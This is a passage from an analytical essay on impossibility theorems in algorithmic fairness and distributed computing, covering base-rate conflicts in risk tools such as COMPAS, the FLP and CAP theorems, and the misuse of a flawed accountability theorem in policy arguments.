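The fairness theorems apply only when base rates differ between groups, and governments can sometimes change those rates. In *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), Sahlgren argues with cautious optimism that collective efforts to remove the inequalities that affect local decisions can make fairness feasible over time.

The argument borrows political philosophy's distinction between hard and soft constraints, which Erman, Furendal and Möller explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*. A hard constraint, such as a law of logic, can't be lifted, while a soft one, such as a shortage of money or political will, only makes an outcome less likely. The theorem is a hard constraint, but the difference between two groups' base rates is a soft one. Sahlgren suggests looking for local settings where the rates are already close, and asking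 what could be achieved later as well as what is feasible now.

Partly closing the gap in base rates would also ease the conflict. By Matsui Smola and Smola's equation, halving the gap doubles the total of FNR and FPR that a given tolerance allows.

Erman and colleagues accept that feasibility matters but deny that it can replace moral judgement. They point out that almost any ideal can be satisfied in a small enough setting, and that society may be better off with a tool that covers more people even if it meets fewer criteria. For example, a state could use its risk tool only in counties where rearrest rates are nearly equal across groups. Defendants elsewhere would depend on judges' unaided predictions, which are subject to the same theorem.

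They also warn against demanding too little. People once considered the abolition of slavery and votes for women infeasible, so a rule that asks only for what seems feasible today can be too conservative. And they ask when unequal base rates matter at all, a question no theorem or feasibility study can answer. A difference between men and women seems important, but perhaps not one between people with different shoe sizes.

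This reply seems right, and it is compatible with Sahlgren's proposal. Reducing inequality is worthwhile even if nobody uses an algorithm. But equal base rates in twenty years won't help someone a court detains this year, so the court still needs a rule for the meantime. Base rates also have to change in people's lives, not just in a resampled dataset.

### Change what happens to people

Green argues that the dilemma looks so severe because researchers examine one decision in isolation. A perfectly accurate risk tool is an exception to the theorems and would satisfy every axiom in Chouldechova's. But if past and present discrimination has left Black defendants at higher risk of reoffending, the tool would still detain a larger share of them and add to their disadvantage.

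Green therefore recommends asking, before choosing a fairness measure, whether the difference between the groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual measures may be enough. Otherwise, reformers should work on what happens before and after the decision.

Before the decision, better access to education, welfare and affordable housing can reduce both crime and the difference in risk. This overlaps with Sahlgren's proposal. After the decision, a court can make a high score less harmful. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and according to Green they observed no increase in reoffending. Other programmes give high-risk people social and material support. Green also cites research that detention reduces crime in the short term but increases it later, with no net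 effect, so detaining fewer people may harm public safety less than it seems.

Suppose a court in Broward County detained everyone with a medium or high COMPAS score. Among defendants who were not rearrested, it would jail 214 more per 1,000 Black defendants than per 1,000 white defendants. If the court ended detention for three quarters of all defendants, and the error rates stayed the same among the rest, the difference would fall to about 54 per 1,000.

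Green describes such reforms as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. That is a little too strong for reforms that change what happens after the decision, because the theorem still applies to the scores and to the people the court continues to detain. These reforms reduce how much depends on the scores. Some decisions can't easily be made less serious. A hospital with too few ventilators can try to buy more, but until they arrive it has to choose between patients.

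### Decide not to deploy the tool

An institution can also refuse the tool, as Amsterdam did when it shelved Smart Check after its pilot. Refusing is right if every version of the tool would wrong people in a way the institution can't justify, or if nobody can collect the data needed to check whether it would. But a fairness theorem alone is a weak reason to refuse, because a person or another system will still make the predictions, and the theorem applies to those too.

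It is better to compare the tool with whatever it would replace. Suppose judges working alone detain 40% of the harmless people in group A and 30% of those in group B. With the tool, they would detain 30% and 10%, and would miss no more reoffenders than before. The gap between the groups doubles from 10 to 20 points, although fewer harmless people in each group go to jail. A rule based only on the gap would exclude the tool. Some people may still object that group B gets most of the benefit, and the court should look for a version that shares it more evenly. But it would be hard to defend the old process to the people in group A whom the tool would have kept out of jail.

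Erman and colleagues likewise say that a predictive model may be the most just option available even where equal base rates are infeasible. Green quotes the legal scholar Martha Minow's warning that such dilemmas can leave decision-makers "paralyzed with inaction". Decision-makers who do nothing are choosing to let the existing process continue.

### Is every limit a design rule?

*The Deterministic Horizon*, the thesis that treats every impossibility result as a design specification, defines exactly what this means. A result qualifies if:

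1. an engineer can calculate where the limit lies from observable facts about the system,
2. the result proves how much performance falls beyond the limit, and
3. it leads to a practical rule for what to do.

The main example is a limit on how many reasoning steps a language model can take before its accuracy collapses. The thesis puts the limit at 19 to 31 steps for twelve designs, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, and recommends that engineers hand a task to external tools when it needs more than twice that many steps. The proof sets only an upper bound on how the limit grows with a model's size. The formula that produces a usable number includes a constant fitted to those twelve designs, so engineers would have to test the formula again on newer designs.

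According to the thesis, two famous theorems about distributed computing have the same three-part structure. Both have a long engineering record, which makes them a good test.

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved the first in 1985. Suppose several computers must agree whether to approve a payment. No two may decide differently, every computer that keeps working must eventually decide, and both answers must be possible. The theorem assumes that the computers follow fixed rules without randomness, that there is no limit on how long a message or a calculation can take, and that one computer may crash. Under these conditions, no method can guarantee agreement, because some sequence of delays can always keep the group undecided forever. A silent computer may have crashed or may just be slow, so the others can't tell whether to wait for it.

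Computers routinely reach agreement like this because engineers relaxed the theorem's assumptions. Michael Ben-Or let the computers flip coins, which makes the probability of eventual agreement 100%, although it remains logically possible that they never agree. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer assumed that delays eventually stay within some limit. Leslie Lamport's Paxos method never produces contradictory decisions, but it can stall while the network is unreliable. Companies accept that risk because long stalls are rare.

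The second is the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Lynch proved in 2002. Suppose data centres in London and New York both record that an account holds $100, and the link between them fails. A customer withdraws the $100 in London, and someone then requests the balance from the New York data centre. It can either return the wrong balance, $100, or not answer. So during a break in the network, a database can't be both consistent (every answer reflects the latest change) and available (every working computer answers every request).

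People summarised this as "two out of three", meaning that a database can have only two of consistency, availability and tolerance of network breaks. In 2012 Brewer called the slogan misleading. Network breaks are rare, and the rest of the time a database can be both consistent and available. Designers can also choose differently for different operations, and each property comes in degrees. In Brewer's example, when a cash machine loses its connection, the bank can let it keep paying out up to a limit, such as $200, and correct the accounts later.

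Neither theorem fits the thesis's definition well. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that endless delay is possible, but they didn't show how likely it is or how long a typical delay lasts. An engineer can't observe that a network will never exceed some delay. The CAP theorem specifies when the conflict arises, but it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong balance or a refused request does. The practical rules came later, from people who knew how networks fail and what customers would tolerate. In a looser sense the thesis is right, because engineers learned from both theorems which assumptions to work on.

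The fairness results come closer in some ways, because an analyst can use the base rates and a tolerance to calculate how accurate a tool has to be and how far it falls short. But they contain no rule for choosing which axiom to relax, and that choice is harder than the bank's. Differences in base rates can last for generations, much longer than the hours a network break usually lasts, and a court can't give back months in jail the way a bank can correct an account the next day.

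The accountability theorem has the right form for a design specification because it includes a threshold that a firm can calculate, a figure for the missing responsibility, and advice about what to change. But its proof fails, so a firm that followed the formula could move below the threshold and wrongly believe that it had solved its accountability problem.

### Impossibility as an excuse

The theorem can support a developer's claim that some gap in error rates is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that the gap is as small as it could be or that the tool is the best available. With COMPAS, the difference in base rates explained only part of the disparity.

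A better question, from the third step of a disparate-impact case, is whether there is an equally effective alternative that does less harm. A developer has to answer it with evidence that an impossibility theorem can't replace: which axiom it gave up and why, how large the remaining gaps are, and which other tools it tried.

Companies can also use claims about autonomy to deflect responsibility. An article on AIhub argues that when a company blames a failure on its system's "autonomous nature", it draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and decided to deploy it. The accountability theorem could make this excuse sound more scientific. A company might say that no individual can be responsible because its agents are above the threshold, even though it chose how much autonomy to give them.

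### Conditional results cited as settled facts

The accountability theorem has already become a premise in other work. Blanchette writes that formal work "has established" that frameworks that place accountability in a single locus fail once autonomy passes a computable threshold, and calls this "a proven impossibility". Blanchette then interprets legal proceedings about criminal risk assessment, algorithmic discrimination and medical AI as examples of the same structural problem, and concludes that institutions should refuse to form authority where they can't attribute a decision's causes.

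The abstract gives the threshold but not the four axioms or the feedback cycle, so a reader can't tell how much the result depends on them.

The cases may not meet the conditions either. A tool like COMPAS only gives a judge a score. If it does only what its supervisors approve, its executive autonomy is zero, and so is its compound autonomy. The theorem then rules nothing out, however hard the score is to explain. Courts do have trouble tracing causes, but they have other ways to deal with that, such as the presumptions in the EU's product liability directive.

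Blanchette also says that a parallel research programme reached the result independently. The published version has a counterexample, so a second derivation of the same statement can't make it true, even though independent proofs normally increase our confidence in a theorem. If the other programme proved a different statement, that statement needs its own checks.

Blanchette's recommendation could still be sensible. A hospital may have good reasons not to let an AI system make decisions that nobody can trace, including patient safety and the difficulty of correcting mistakes. Those reasons need evidence from hospitals and don't depend on the theorem.

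Anyone who cites an impossibility theorem in a policy document can avoid most of these problems by including its conditions in the same sentence. "Fair algorithms are impossible" is false as a summary of Chouldechova's result. An accurate summary would be: "If 50% of one group and 40% of another reoffend, a yes-or-no tool whose positive predictions are sometimes right and sometimes wrong can't have the same predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups." A legislator who reads this version knows to ask whether those figures are right, how large the gaps between the groups would be, and which of the three measures matters most for the decision.
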